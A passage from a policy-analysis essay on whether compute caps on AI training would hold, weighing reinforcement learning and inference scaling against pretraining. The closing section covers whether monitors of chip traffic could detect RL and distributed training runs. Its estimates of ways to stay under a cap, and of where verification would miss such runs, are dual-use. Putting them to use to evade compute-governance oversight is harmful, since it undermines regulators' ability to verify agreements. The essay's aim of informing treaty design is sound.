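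The ceiling also depended on the training method. Most of the adjustments Khatri and colleagues tried changed only how quickly a model approached its ceiling, but a few raised the ceiling. Computing the model's final layer with more numerical precision, for instance, raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write longer answers slowed progress at first but also raised the ceiling. A developer under a cap could therefore improve a fixed base model further through research that uses almost no FLOP.

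### Ord's exchange rates

Ord has used OpenAI's charts to estimate how reinforcement learning compares with other uses of compute. When OpenAI announced o1, it published one chart showing how the model's accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest rose with training compute, and another showing how it rose with inference compute. Each chart covered about a hundredfold increase in compute, over which accuracy rose from about 33 to 66 per cent with more reinforcement learning and from about 20 to 80 per cent with more inference.

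The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep as the line for inference, so the same improvement takes twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. Matching a tenfold increase in inference compute takes a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, and matching a hundredfold increase takes a ten-thousandfold increase. Ord checked this against a later chart for o3, in which accuracy rose from about 26 to 88 per cent over four orders of magnitude of reinforcement learning compute.

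Adding an exchange rate for pretraining makes reinforcement learning look worse still. At the rate Ord used in his example of a capped model, a thousandfold increase in inference is worth roughly a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, about the size of each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4. A thousandfold increase in inference corresponds to a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. In general, then:

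- equivalent increase in inference ≈ (increase in reinforcement learning)^(1/2)
- equivalent increase in pretraining ≈ (increase in reinforcement learning)^(1/3)

R1's post-training used about a fifth of the FLOP that MIRI's draft agreement would allow. On Ord's figures, using the whole allowance would improve on R1 about as much as making its answers 2.2 times as long, or using 1.7 times as much compute for pretraining. A cap on post-training could therefore be off by a factor of five and only modestly change the best model anyone could build under it.

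This is consistent with the much larger value of R1's own post-training. Reinforcement learning initially used very little compute, so developers could scale it up many times before it added much to the cost of training. Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had already increased it about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and he expected the cheap gains to end at around that point.

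The exchange rates are based on little evidence. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, and nearly all the accuracy figures come from one mathematics contest. Ord thinks the straight lines are the middle of an S-shaped curve, in which case the slopes won't hold far outside the range that OpenAI plotted. He attributes the poor scaling partly to how little a model learns from each attempt. Per FLOP, it gets less than a ten-thousandth of the information it gets from predicting text. This disadvantage would have to grow during training to explain the shallow slope, because a constant one would raise the compute needed for every level of performance by the same factor and leave the slope unchanged.

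Treating training and inference as interchangeable is also a problem, because longer reasoning eventually stops improving performance, and reinforcement learning may raise the level at which it stops. A comparison made where longer reasoning still helps misses that benefit, which could be the more important one for someone trying to reach a prohibited capability.

### New abilities or easier access to old ones

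If reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at things its base could already do occasionally, then the base sets a hard limit. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They gave each model many attempts at every problem and asked whether at least one was right. This measure is called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. To estimate it, a tester generates n answers, with n at least as large as k, counts the correct ones, c, and works out the chance that a random selection of k contains at least one of them:

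pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k from the n − c wrong answers) / (ways to choose k from all n answers)

The number of attempts allowed per problem can change which model scores higher. Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt, and that after reinforcement learning it always solves 80 of them and never solves the other 20. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 2 per cent of the problems on average and the trained model solves 80 per cent. With 256 attempts, the base model solves more than 99 per cent at least once on average, while the trained model still solves 80 per cent.

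Yue and colleagues found the same kind of crossover in real models. They tested several open-weight models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 attempts on the hardest problems. The versions with reinforcement learning solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. Each base model could also solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. In contrast, a model distilled from a stronger teacher solved problems that its base had not solved in any number of attempts.

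Guessing could explain some of this. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. But Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind some of the base models' rare successes and found valid reasoning for most of the problems they checked. The pattern also held in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes the tests. The basic result therefore seems sound for the models they studied.

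Those models had mostly gone through fairly short training runs on a narrow range of problems. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps, using about 16,000 chip-hours and 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following. On many tasks, the trained model beat its starting model however many attempts both were given, and it solved some logic puzzles that the starting model never did. It improved most where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks where the starting model was already strong, the range of problems it could solve stayed the same or shrank after training.

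*ProRL* is good evidence that long reinforcement learning runs can add abilities, but it is unclear whether a plain base model would have gained as much. Liu and colleagues started with a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so it had already learned to reason from a much larger teacher.

How often the model earns a reward could reconcile the two studies. With 16 attempts at each question, as in R1-Zero's training, a problem that the model solves once in a thousand tries gives it a correct answer to learn from only 1.6 per cent of the time. A short run will therefore mostly improve what the model can already do fairly often. But as the model improves, it begins to earn rewards on some of the harder problems too. A long run with a good range of difficulty could eventually teach it to solve problems that the base model never would have, which a short run wouldn't show.

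Reinforcement learning can be a serious way around a cap even if it teaches the model nothing new, so which study is right matters less for a cap than one might expect. Suppose training raises a model's success rate from one in a thousand tries to one in two. A user who can't check answers would get little from the original model and a great deal from the improved one. Even where checking is easy, the improvement cuts the inference needed for a correct answer by a factor of about 500.

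If Yue and colleagues are right, though, a regulator could estimate the possible gain in advance. An inspector with access to a base model could sample it a thousand times on each of a set of difficult problems, and treat the problems it solved at least once as an upper limit on what reinforcement learning would later make reliable. *ProRL* suggests that this limit would sometimes be too low. Even if Yue and colleagues are right, a developer with access to a stronger teacher model could exceed the limit by distillation.

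### When progress sped up

The overall rate of progress is a different kind of evidence. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year among reasoning models and 6 points a year among other models. But the two figures cover mostly different periods, so the faster rise would also reflect anything else that improved after 2024. The non-reasoning series runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and the reasoning series runs from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

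Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight possible growth curves by how well each predicted later data. On three of four measures, the best fit was a pair of separate straight lines, in which reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI warned that it couldn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning, inference compute and written-out reasoning, because developers adopted all of them within a few months.

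Those three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer and reinforcement learning works best. In the fourth, WeirdML, a model gets five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without outside tools. WeirdML scores showed no acceleration, which might mean the benefits of reinforcement learning don't spread far beyond the tasks developers train on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

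The acceleration may also have begun before reasoning models were released. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration on its index to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons, which measure the length of software tasks a model can complete, dates it to October 2024. Statistical breakpoints are rarely exact to within a few months, but if the earlier date is right, better data or ordinary post-training could have started the acceleration.

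Pretraining is unlikely to explain it. Overfeed.news reports that OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, but only to 0.902 for o3 two years later. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data and found that the loss fell by just 0.022 a year until February 2026. Yet the public index rose by almost 15 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5.2 Pro, which came out in December 2025. Google's models held the record for part of that time, and Google hasn't published comparable losses, but most of the record-holders were OpenAI's.

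### The return of pretraining

Since February 2026, the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast as before. Mowshowitz dates the change to GPT-5.3. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761, and an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732. GPT-4o gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 40 per cent, and the unreleased model gives it 48 per cent. Pachocki attributes the first of the year's groundbreaking results in mathematics to models with a loss of around 0.76.

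The change was less abrupt at Anthropic. Among the Claude models that 机器之心 lists, loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, has since reached 0.237. The company's best internal model had reached 0.225 by November, which would mean loss has fallen about twice as fast since April as it did before. The list has no models between February 2025 and April 2026, so a sharper drop could have occurred in that period.

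机器之心 reports that Cotra and Denain estimated a four- to tenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss but saw no comparable change in the capability index. The record in the public scores also kept rising at its earlier rate of about 15 points a year from December 2025 to June 2026.

GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score on Anthropic's index was 10 points higher. At that rate, the 0.141 fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra should have added 50 points by itself. The actual difference was only 27 points, including whatever OpenAI gained from another year and a half of reinforcement learning. Points at the top of the index may be harder to gain. Gains from reinforcement learning may also have begun to slow, as Ord predicted, while better pretraining made up the difference.

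Anthropic's figures are evidence against a complete stall. Between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.1 in August, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.248 while the index rose by 4.7 points. An internal model from August had nearly the same loss as Fable 5.2 but scored 3.6 points lower. Something other than next-token prediction was still producing gains within a few months, but these figures aren't enough to tell whether it was more reinforcement learning, better training tasks or a better way of running the model.

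Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining as supplying the knowledge and post-training as giving the model access to it. If this is right, reinforcement learning on a fixed base should eventually stop improving the model, and developers would need a better base to make further progress. The return to pretraining in 2026 is consistent with this account, but companies might also have returned to it because it had become the better investment.

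Either way, it would help defenders of caps only if the better base models took more compute to train. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has been so fast that a model's loss is now a much better guide to its ability than its total training compute. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP for a single run. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP, which OpenAI hasn't published. Without that plot, we can't tell how much of the recent improvement a training cap would have prevented.

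### An experiment that would settle it

The published comparisons all change several things at once. A better test would start with base models trained by the same recipe on the same data, but with different amounts of compute, such as 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Researchers would train copies of each model with different amounts of reinforcement learning, from none up to as much compute as its pretraining used. They would then test every version with the same limits on answer length, using both one attempt and a thousand.

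To separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of better data, researchers would fine-tune another copy of each base model on correct solutions to the same problems. The tests would also need tasks unlike those in training, including some that software can't grade. If defenders of caps are right, the smaller models' scores will level off below those of the larger models, however much reinforcement learning they get. If the smaller models instead keep catching up, a cap on pretraining will only delay a determined developer.

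Shen and colleagues have done work of this kind on a small scale. The full grid would cost a frontier company a noticeable share of its budget, mostly for the largest base model. The part that uses V3-Base would be much cheaper because that model is public. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with R1-Zero, running reinforcement learning on V3-Base up to MIRI's limit of 10^23 FLOP would need roughly 0.6 to 1.7 million chip-hours, or $1.3 million to $3.4 million at $2 an hour. A government considering such a limit could pay for this run to find out what the limit would permit.

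## How far inference compute can replace training compute

A developer pays for reinforcement learning once, and everyone who later uses the model benefits, but someone has to pay for inference compute again with every answer. Replacing training with inference may therefore be cheap for a person with ten hard questions but unaffordable for a company with a hundred million customers. The two sides also disagree about whether Ord's steady exchange rate between training and inference compute holds over several orders of magnitude or the benefit runs out much sooner.

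### Longer answers, more samples and more agents

The simplest way to spend more inference compute is to let a model write a longer chain of thought. If the task involves tools such as a code editor, the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and one attempt can run to millions of tokens. That is more text than current models can take in at once, so the software around the model periodically replaces earlier steps with a summary.

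A user can also run many attempts at the same problem and keep the best one. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time needs 459 attempts for a 99 per cent chance of at least one success, since 1 − 0.99^459 ≈ 0.99. The attempts can run in parallel, whereas a chain of thought has to be generated step by step.

Someone then has to find the right answer among the 459. Automatic checking takes very little compute when the answer is a formal proof or a program with a good set of tests. For other questions, the usual method is to take the most common answer. According to lecture slides from Stanford (2026), this raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, from 33.6 to 50.3 per cent on the MATH benchmark, but the improvement stopped before 100 samples. Voting fails when the model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. If it gives that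 wrong answer 40 per cent of the time and the right answer 30 per cent, more samples only make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

An unreliable checker causes a similar problem. Suppose a model is right once in a thousand attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 1 in 100 wrong ones. Only about 9 per cent of the accepted answers are right, however many attempts the user runs. If checking an answer takes a laboratory experiment, the checks may also cost far more than the inference.

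Teams of agents combine these methods. One copy of a model divides a task, other copies work on the parts at the same time, and more copies review the results. This works best when the parts don't depend much on each other and the reviewers can reliably spot bad work.

### The early exchange rates

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI made the original estimate of this tradeoff in 2023, before there were reasoning models. They studied five techniques, including repeated sampling and chain of thought. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb that each technique can cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten if the other increases by somewhat more than a factor of ten. For the programming model AlphaCode, about 30 times as much sampling made up for training with a tenth of the compute. Villalobos and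 Atkinson thought that combining techniques might increase the saving to a factor of 100 to 1,000. In the special case where answers were easy to check and failures did no harm, they expected a millionfold increase in inference compute to replace a thousandfold increase in training compute.

Pistillo and Villalobos later gave a somewhat wider range. They estimated that for most tasks, 100 to 1,000 times as much inference could replace about 100 times as much training, after which performance usually levelled off. For mathematics and programming, they estimated that 100,000 to 1 million times as much inference could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. In one of the experiments they cite, ten times as many samples helped as much as five times as much training compute. That is about 0.7 orders of magnitude of training for each order of magnitude of inference, the same rate that Ord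 used.

They wanted regulators to convert extra inference into training compute and add it to a model's total, but their baseline makes this hard to apply. They put normal inference for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP at about 10^11 FLOP per request, which is roughly what such a model needs to write a single token. In their example, a developer uses 10^15 FLOP per request instead. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, although it is four, and would treat the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP. A 91-billion-parameter model would reach 10^15 FLOP after about 5,500 tokens, which is an ordinary length for a chain of thought. Their exchange rates make more sense if extra inference is measured as a multiple of the compute used for an ordinary answer.

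Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* notes that trading inference compute for training compute works only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, so these rates are unlikely to hold indefinitely.

### Ruiloba Portilla's measurements

Ruiloba Portilla used much newer data, matching benchmark results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute. His main comparisons use four tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), AIME 2025, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), and a test of reasoning about long documents. For each test, he sorted the runs into eight bands by how many tokens the model wrote, then averaged the ten best scores in each band.

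Scores levelled off at high token counts, both overall and among the models from each half-year. These plateaus don't show that any one model stopped improving when it had more tokens to use, because the token bands contain different models. They show only that the models that wrote the most didn't outscore those that wrote less. A weak model may write more because it has trouble solving the problems. Scores on any test with a maximum will also flatten as the best models approach it.

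Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate comes from GPQA Diamond. To score 70 per cent, models trained on about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained on about 10^25 needed 111,300. That is a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. He gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, so he may have misread the factor of 14 as 1.4.

The token counts also cover a whole run of the benchmark rather than one question. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the models wrote about 8,000 and 560 tokens per question, or fewer if the testers asked each question more than once. This doesn't affect the ratio, but taking 1.6 million tokens as the figure for one answer would overstate it about 200 times.

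The extra inference needed looks even smaller when measured in operations instead of tokens. If developers increase parameters and training text in proportion, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so each token takes about a third as many operations. Writing 14 times as many tokens then takes only about 4.5 times as much compute. On that basis, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 0.7 orders of magnitude more inference compute, half of what Ruiloba Portilla reports.

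The estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. He grouped models into training-compute bands half an order of magnitude wide, so models from bands a factor of ten apart could differ by as little as 3 times or as much as 30. For most closed models, outsiders estimated the training compute. His estimate also covers only one tenfold step at one score on one test, so it doesn't show whether the rate would hold for the three orders of magnitude in Ord's example.

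### Two models released together

A cleaner comparison in the same study is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. Training the larger one took nine times as much compute. Both are mixture-of-experts models, with 3.6 billion and 5.1 billion active parameters, so generating a token with the larger one takes only 1.4 times as many operations.

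The larger model scored higher at every token budget, but the benefit of extra tokens depended heavily on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to gain more than the smaller one on the benchmarks that Epoch AI rates as harder. Each gain is estimated from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort, so the individual ratios aren't very reliable.

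Ruiloba Portilla's results suggest that inference replaces training least effectively on harder, longer tasks, although he concludes the opposite. If the larger model gains more from additional tokens, the smaller one falls further behind as both use more. On SciCode, extra reasoning widened the gap that more training had created. A treaty against superintelligence is mainly concerned with hard tasks, so his results are more favorable to caps than his summary implies.

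### When the savings run out

Ruiloba Portilla's token counts can be used to estimate when extra inference uses up the compute saved in training. Suppose a developer trains two dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token, and uses 20 training tokens per parameter for each, a common rule for using training compute efficiently. Training a model with N parameters then takes 6N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP by the 6N rule. A budget of 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with 91 billion parameters, and 10^25 FLOP is enough for one with 289 billion.

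If both models score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond with the token counts above, one run of the benchmark takes:

- larger model: 2 × (289 × 10^9) × 111,300 ≈ 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP
- smaller model: 2 × (91 × 10^9) × 1,600,000 ≈ 2.9 × 10^17 FLOP

The smaller model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP less to train, but it uses 2.3 × 10^17 FLOP more on every run. The extra inference compute therefore cancels the training saving after about 40 million runs, or nearly 8 billion questions. A research team that asked 1,000 questions a day would take more than 21,000 years to reach that number. A chatbot with 300 million users, each asking one such question a day, would reach it in less than four weeks.

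Larger substitutions use up the saved training compute sooner. Suppose a 100-fold cut in training compute requires 1,000 times as much inference compute, the high end of Pistillo and Villalobos's range for most tasks. If an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, the 91-billion-parameter model would have to write a million tokens to match a model trained on 10^26 FLOP. The extra inference would use up the saved training compute after about 550 million answers, which a popular service could produce in a couple of days.

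These figures depend on the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, which developers increasingly ignore. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that models shrink by about 42 per cent a year relative to the size the rule recommends. Smaller models use less compute for each token of reasoning, though they may need more tokens.

A training cap would therefore limit what a company can profitably offer to the public, but it would do much less to stop someone who is willing to pay heavily for each answer to a few valuable problems.

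### Falling prices

The price of a given level of performance is falling so quickly that amounts of inference too expensive to be routine today may soon be ordinary. For each model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Ruiloba Portilla multiplied the number of tokens the model generated by its price per token. He then tracked the cheapest model to reach each of several scores. The price fell by a median factor of 73 a year. The average weighted by statistical precision was 32,000, largely because o1 had been unusually expensive for its score. Without the group of results that included o1, the weighted average was 27.

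If the price falls by a factor of 27 to 73 a year, it falls tenfold every six to eight months. An answer that costs 10,000 times the normal price today would then cost today's normal price in two to three years. Epoch AI similarly argues, in its reply to Ord, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls so fast that the burden on users may not last.

An agreement that stopped training could considerably slow the fall in the cost of inference, because much of that fall comes from new models. The cheapest model that reaches a given score usually changes from year to year. Someone running an old model benefits only from cheaper chips and better software for running models. Ruiloba Portilla's figures don't separate these causes, so they probably overstate how fast inference would get cheaper under a cap.

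### Tests with much larger budgets

The runs behind Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate used at most a few thousand tokens per question. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has allowed far more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models from OpenAI and Anthropic on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. They compared these scores with scores at the budgets that published tests typically use. The last column below shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

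| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
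| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The models gained almost nothing on TerminalBench, but the budget rose by only 37 per cent, and all six were still improving at the limit. On HealthBench, all six had stopped improving within the typical budget. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the study used only 12 problems and the gains varied widely between models.

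The strongest evidence of continued improvement comes from cybersecurity. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), AISI and the security firm Irregular gave models 10 to 50 times the usual token budget. Each doubling of tokens raised AISI's success rate by about the same amount, and about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. McFadyen and colleagues later found that all ten models they tested on similar tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

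AISI's *More compute, more capability* also estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model's success rate drops to 80 per cent. For the best models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million.

That jump doesn't necessarily mean inference is replacing training. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from taking on a bigger task, which would also cost more for a person to do. AISI found that the tokens needed rise roughly with human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. A task ten times as long therefore takes five to ten times as many tokens, and a week's work can take billions. AISI's simulated attack on a computer network, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model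 completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A low token limit stops a model partway through tasks like this. Raising the limit lets the model finish, but a model with far more training might also need tens of millions of tokens.

### What the tests count as success

McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and gave it credit if any of them was right. In half of the runs on the five main benchmarks, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. A user who needed the model's help with such a question couldn't give this feedback, because they wouldn't know the answer.

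Even in the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted the best submission, which a real user might not recognise. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

The same caution applies to running several attempts in parallel. Dividing the maximum budget among ten attempts, instead of giving it all to one, raised the average success rate from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent on FrontierMath. These gains again assume that someone can pick out the successful attempt. Newer models gained less from parallel attempts because they made better use of one long attempt.

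Extra inference therefore looks most dangerous in fields where real-world results quickly show whether an attempt worked. A hacker learns at once whether an attack has gained access to a system, and an AI developer can often measure whether a change makes training faster. Someone planning a biological weapon usually can't test a model's advice so quickly.

### Newer models use more tokens well

The newest models in AISI's tests gained more from large inference budgets than older ones did. McFadyen and colleagues found that the newer models mainly solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably, and that they saved tokens less consistently. METR (2026), in a note on measuring model ability, similarly finds some reason to believe that new models can reach certain scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any price.

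If a better model gets more out of each token, inference and training work together, and no inference budget will fully make up for a weak model. This supports caps only if the better model had more training compute, which a newer model doesn't necessarily have. Developers may have taught the recent models to manage long tasks through better reinforcement learning and software, both of which could also help a model that stays under a cap. None of AISI's comparisons hold these methods fixed while varying the amount of training.

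### Reasoning past the length used in training

Plateaus may partly reflect the length of the chains of thought a model was trained on. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for Forethought, Tillman (2026) asks whether a model keeps improving when it uses more compute on a task than it ever did in training. For example, a model trained on chains of thought of up to 100,000 tokens might have stopped improving by the millionth token, or it might still be improving. Tillman calls continued improvement "compute extrapolation".

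A single unusually long training task shouldn't affect the measurement, so Tillman defines the training limit, M, by where most of the training happened. At least 99 per cent of the training compute goes to tasks that individually use no more than M FLOP. The ceiling is the multiple of M at which the model stops improving. The slope compares the model's progress beyond M with what the earlier part of its curve predicts:

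slope = (actual score − score at M) / (predicted score − score at M)

If a model scores 50 per cent at M and has gained 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute up to that point, the curve predicts 70 per cent at 100 times M. If it reaches 60 per cent instead, its slope is 0.5, because it has gained 10 points rather than the predicted 20.

In a November 2026 essay, Tillman says there is good evidence that o1 and R1 had little or no ability to extrapolate, and that companies only began to master extrapolation in the preceding year, perhaps only in some fields. Tillman expects higher ceilings in areas like mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can check its progress. If that is right, plateaus in data from 2024 and 2025 are a poor guide to what later models can do.

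If a model can't extrapolate to attempts longer than those it was trained on, a cap that counts the compute used for rollouts would limit how long the model could usefully think. For it to make good use of 100 million tokens, the developer would have to train it on attempts of about that length. For a 91-billion-parameter model, at 8 operations per parameter per token, each such rollout takes about 7.3 × 10^19 FLOP. MIRI's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would allow fewer than 1,400 of them, enough for 16 attempts at each of 85 questions. The same limit would allow about 17 million rollouts of 8,000 tokens.

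Extrapolation removes that protection, because a developer could stay under the cap by training the model on millions of short problems and leave the long reasoning for inference, where the training limit doesn't apply. AISI's results are consistent with models extrapolating this way but don't establish it. The models that kept improving at 50 million tokens may have been trained on attempts of that length, and their developers haven't published how long the training attempts were.

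### Measuring the exchange rate directly

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Brown proposes that evaluators report a curve of performance against compute instead of a single score. Such curves would make plateaus easier to see, but estimating an exchange rate between training and inference compute also requires comparing models that differ in little except training compute.

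Researchers could start with the two gpt-oss models. Epoch AI estimates that the smaller took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train and the larger about 4.9 × 10^24, which would put them on either side of MIRI's cap. They could run both with budgets of a few thousand to a billion tokens per task, on some problems that a computer can check and others that it can't, and count only the answer the model finally chose. If the smaller model can always match the larger one with a roughly constant multiple of its tokens, Ord's steady exchange rate is about right for those tasks. If the multiple keeps growing until no budget is enough, the defenders of caps are right. OpenAI would also need to disclose how long the models' training rollouts were, so that researchers could tell a failure to extrapolate beyond that length from a lack of ability.

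AISI's runs at its 50-million-token limit cost $10 on average. At that rate, a billion tokens would cost about $200. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks, with up to a billion tokens per attempt, would then cost at most $100,000 per model, and probably much less for models as small as these.

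## Whether monitors can see reinforcement learning and inference runs

Most plans for detecting violations of a training cap assume that a dangerous training run will be pretraining, in which thousands of closely linked chips work as one machine for months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) focuses on pretraining but notes that a future agreement might have to focus on post-training or inference. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, so monitors that look for signs of pretraining could miss it.

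### Traffic between chips

In pretraining, a developer runs many copies of the model on different batches of text. After each batch, the copies have to combine their gradients (the calculated adjustments to every parameter) before continuing. Copies that only answer questions don't need to exchange anything.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) compare the estimated data traffic of training and inference for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1. In training, each group of chips that holds a copy of the model has to send about 1.3 terabytes of gradients and receive as much at every step, or about 270 gigabytes a second if a step takes ten seconds. A group of 72 chips running inference writes at most about 10,000 tokens a second per chip, which at two bytes a token is 1.4 megabytes a second for the group. On a small test cluster with four chips,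 they measured a similar gap, with about 1 gigabyte a second for training and 10 kilobytes a second for inference.

Reinforcement learning falls between pretraining and inference. The chips that update the model exchange gradients, as in pretraining. The chips that generate rollouts only need new weights from time to time, and they send back text. Developers therefore often run the two jobs on separate chips. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes this arrangement on AMD hardware, with one system training the model and a pool of others generating rollouts.

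*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) reports how a training run for a 106-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect divided its chips. The run used 60 servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each. Sixteen servers trained the model and 44 generated rollouts, so nearly three-quarters of the 480 chips did only inference. Only the 128 chips that trained the model did work resembling pretraining.

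### Reinforcement learning over the internet

All of INTELLECT-3's chips were in one cluster with fast links. Prime Intellect had already tried spreading the work out, as Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe in *INTELLECT-2*. They updated a 32-billion-parameter model on a central cluster, while outside contributors around the world wrote the rollouts on their own machines. Each round had four steps:

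1. The central cluster sent out the model's weights, 62 gigabytes in all. This took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits a second.
2. The contributors' machines wrote 16 answers to each of 256 mathematics and programming problems.
3. Prime Intellect's software checked that the contributors had used the right model, usually within a minute.
4. The central cluster updated the model eight times on the verified answers, while the contributors worked on the next batch.

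The answers add very little traffic. If all 4,096 were 10,000 tokens long, their text would take up about 82 megabytes, less than 1/700 the size of the weights. The updates took about 22 minutes, so the central cluster rarely had to wait for data. The contributors always worked with weights at least two rounds old, but this seems to do little harm. In tests on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, delays of up to four rounds didn't slow learning.

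Jaghouar and colleagues report that inference used about 4.5 times as much compute as training. A model with N parameters is usually estimated to need 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on one, so this ratio would mean generating more than 13 tokens for each one used in training. The run did discard many answers that the model could not learn from, but the 4.5 figure may reflect the chips' capacity rather than the operations they performed.

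The resulting model was only slightly better than the starting model, QwQ-32B. Its score on the 2024 AIME contest rose from 76.6 to 78.8 per cent, but its score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5. QwQ-32B had already gone through a lot of reinforcement learning, which probably left little to gain. INTELLECT-3 scored 90.8 per cent on AIME, compared with 84.6 for the version that the base model's own developer had post-trained. But INTELLECT-3 had fast links, and before its reinforcement learning it had also learned from examples written by a later version of R1. The two projects therefore show that reinforcement learning over the internet is practical, but not that it can produce a large gain.

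Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers pretraining harder to adapt to scattered hardware than fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. He says the largest published run using the leading distributed method took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of what MIRI's draft would allow. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest decentralised run at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Rahman's simulations suggest that much larger runs are feasible, but they extrapolate well beyond any published experiment.

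### Chips sold for inference

To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, so memory speed and size often matter more than arithmetic speed. Pretraining depends more on arithmetic, and export controls have mostly followed the needs of pretraining. American rules use performance thresholds to define which chips they restrict (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

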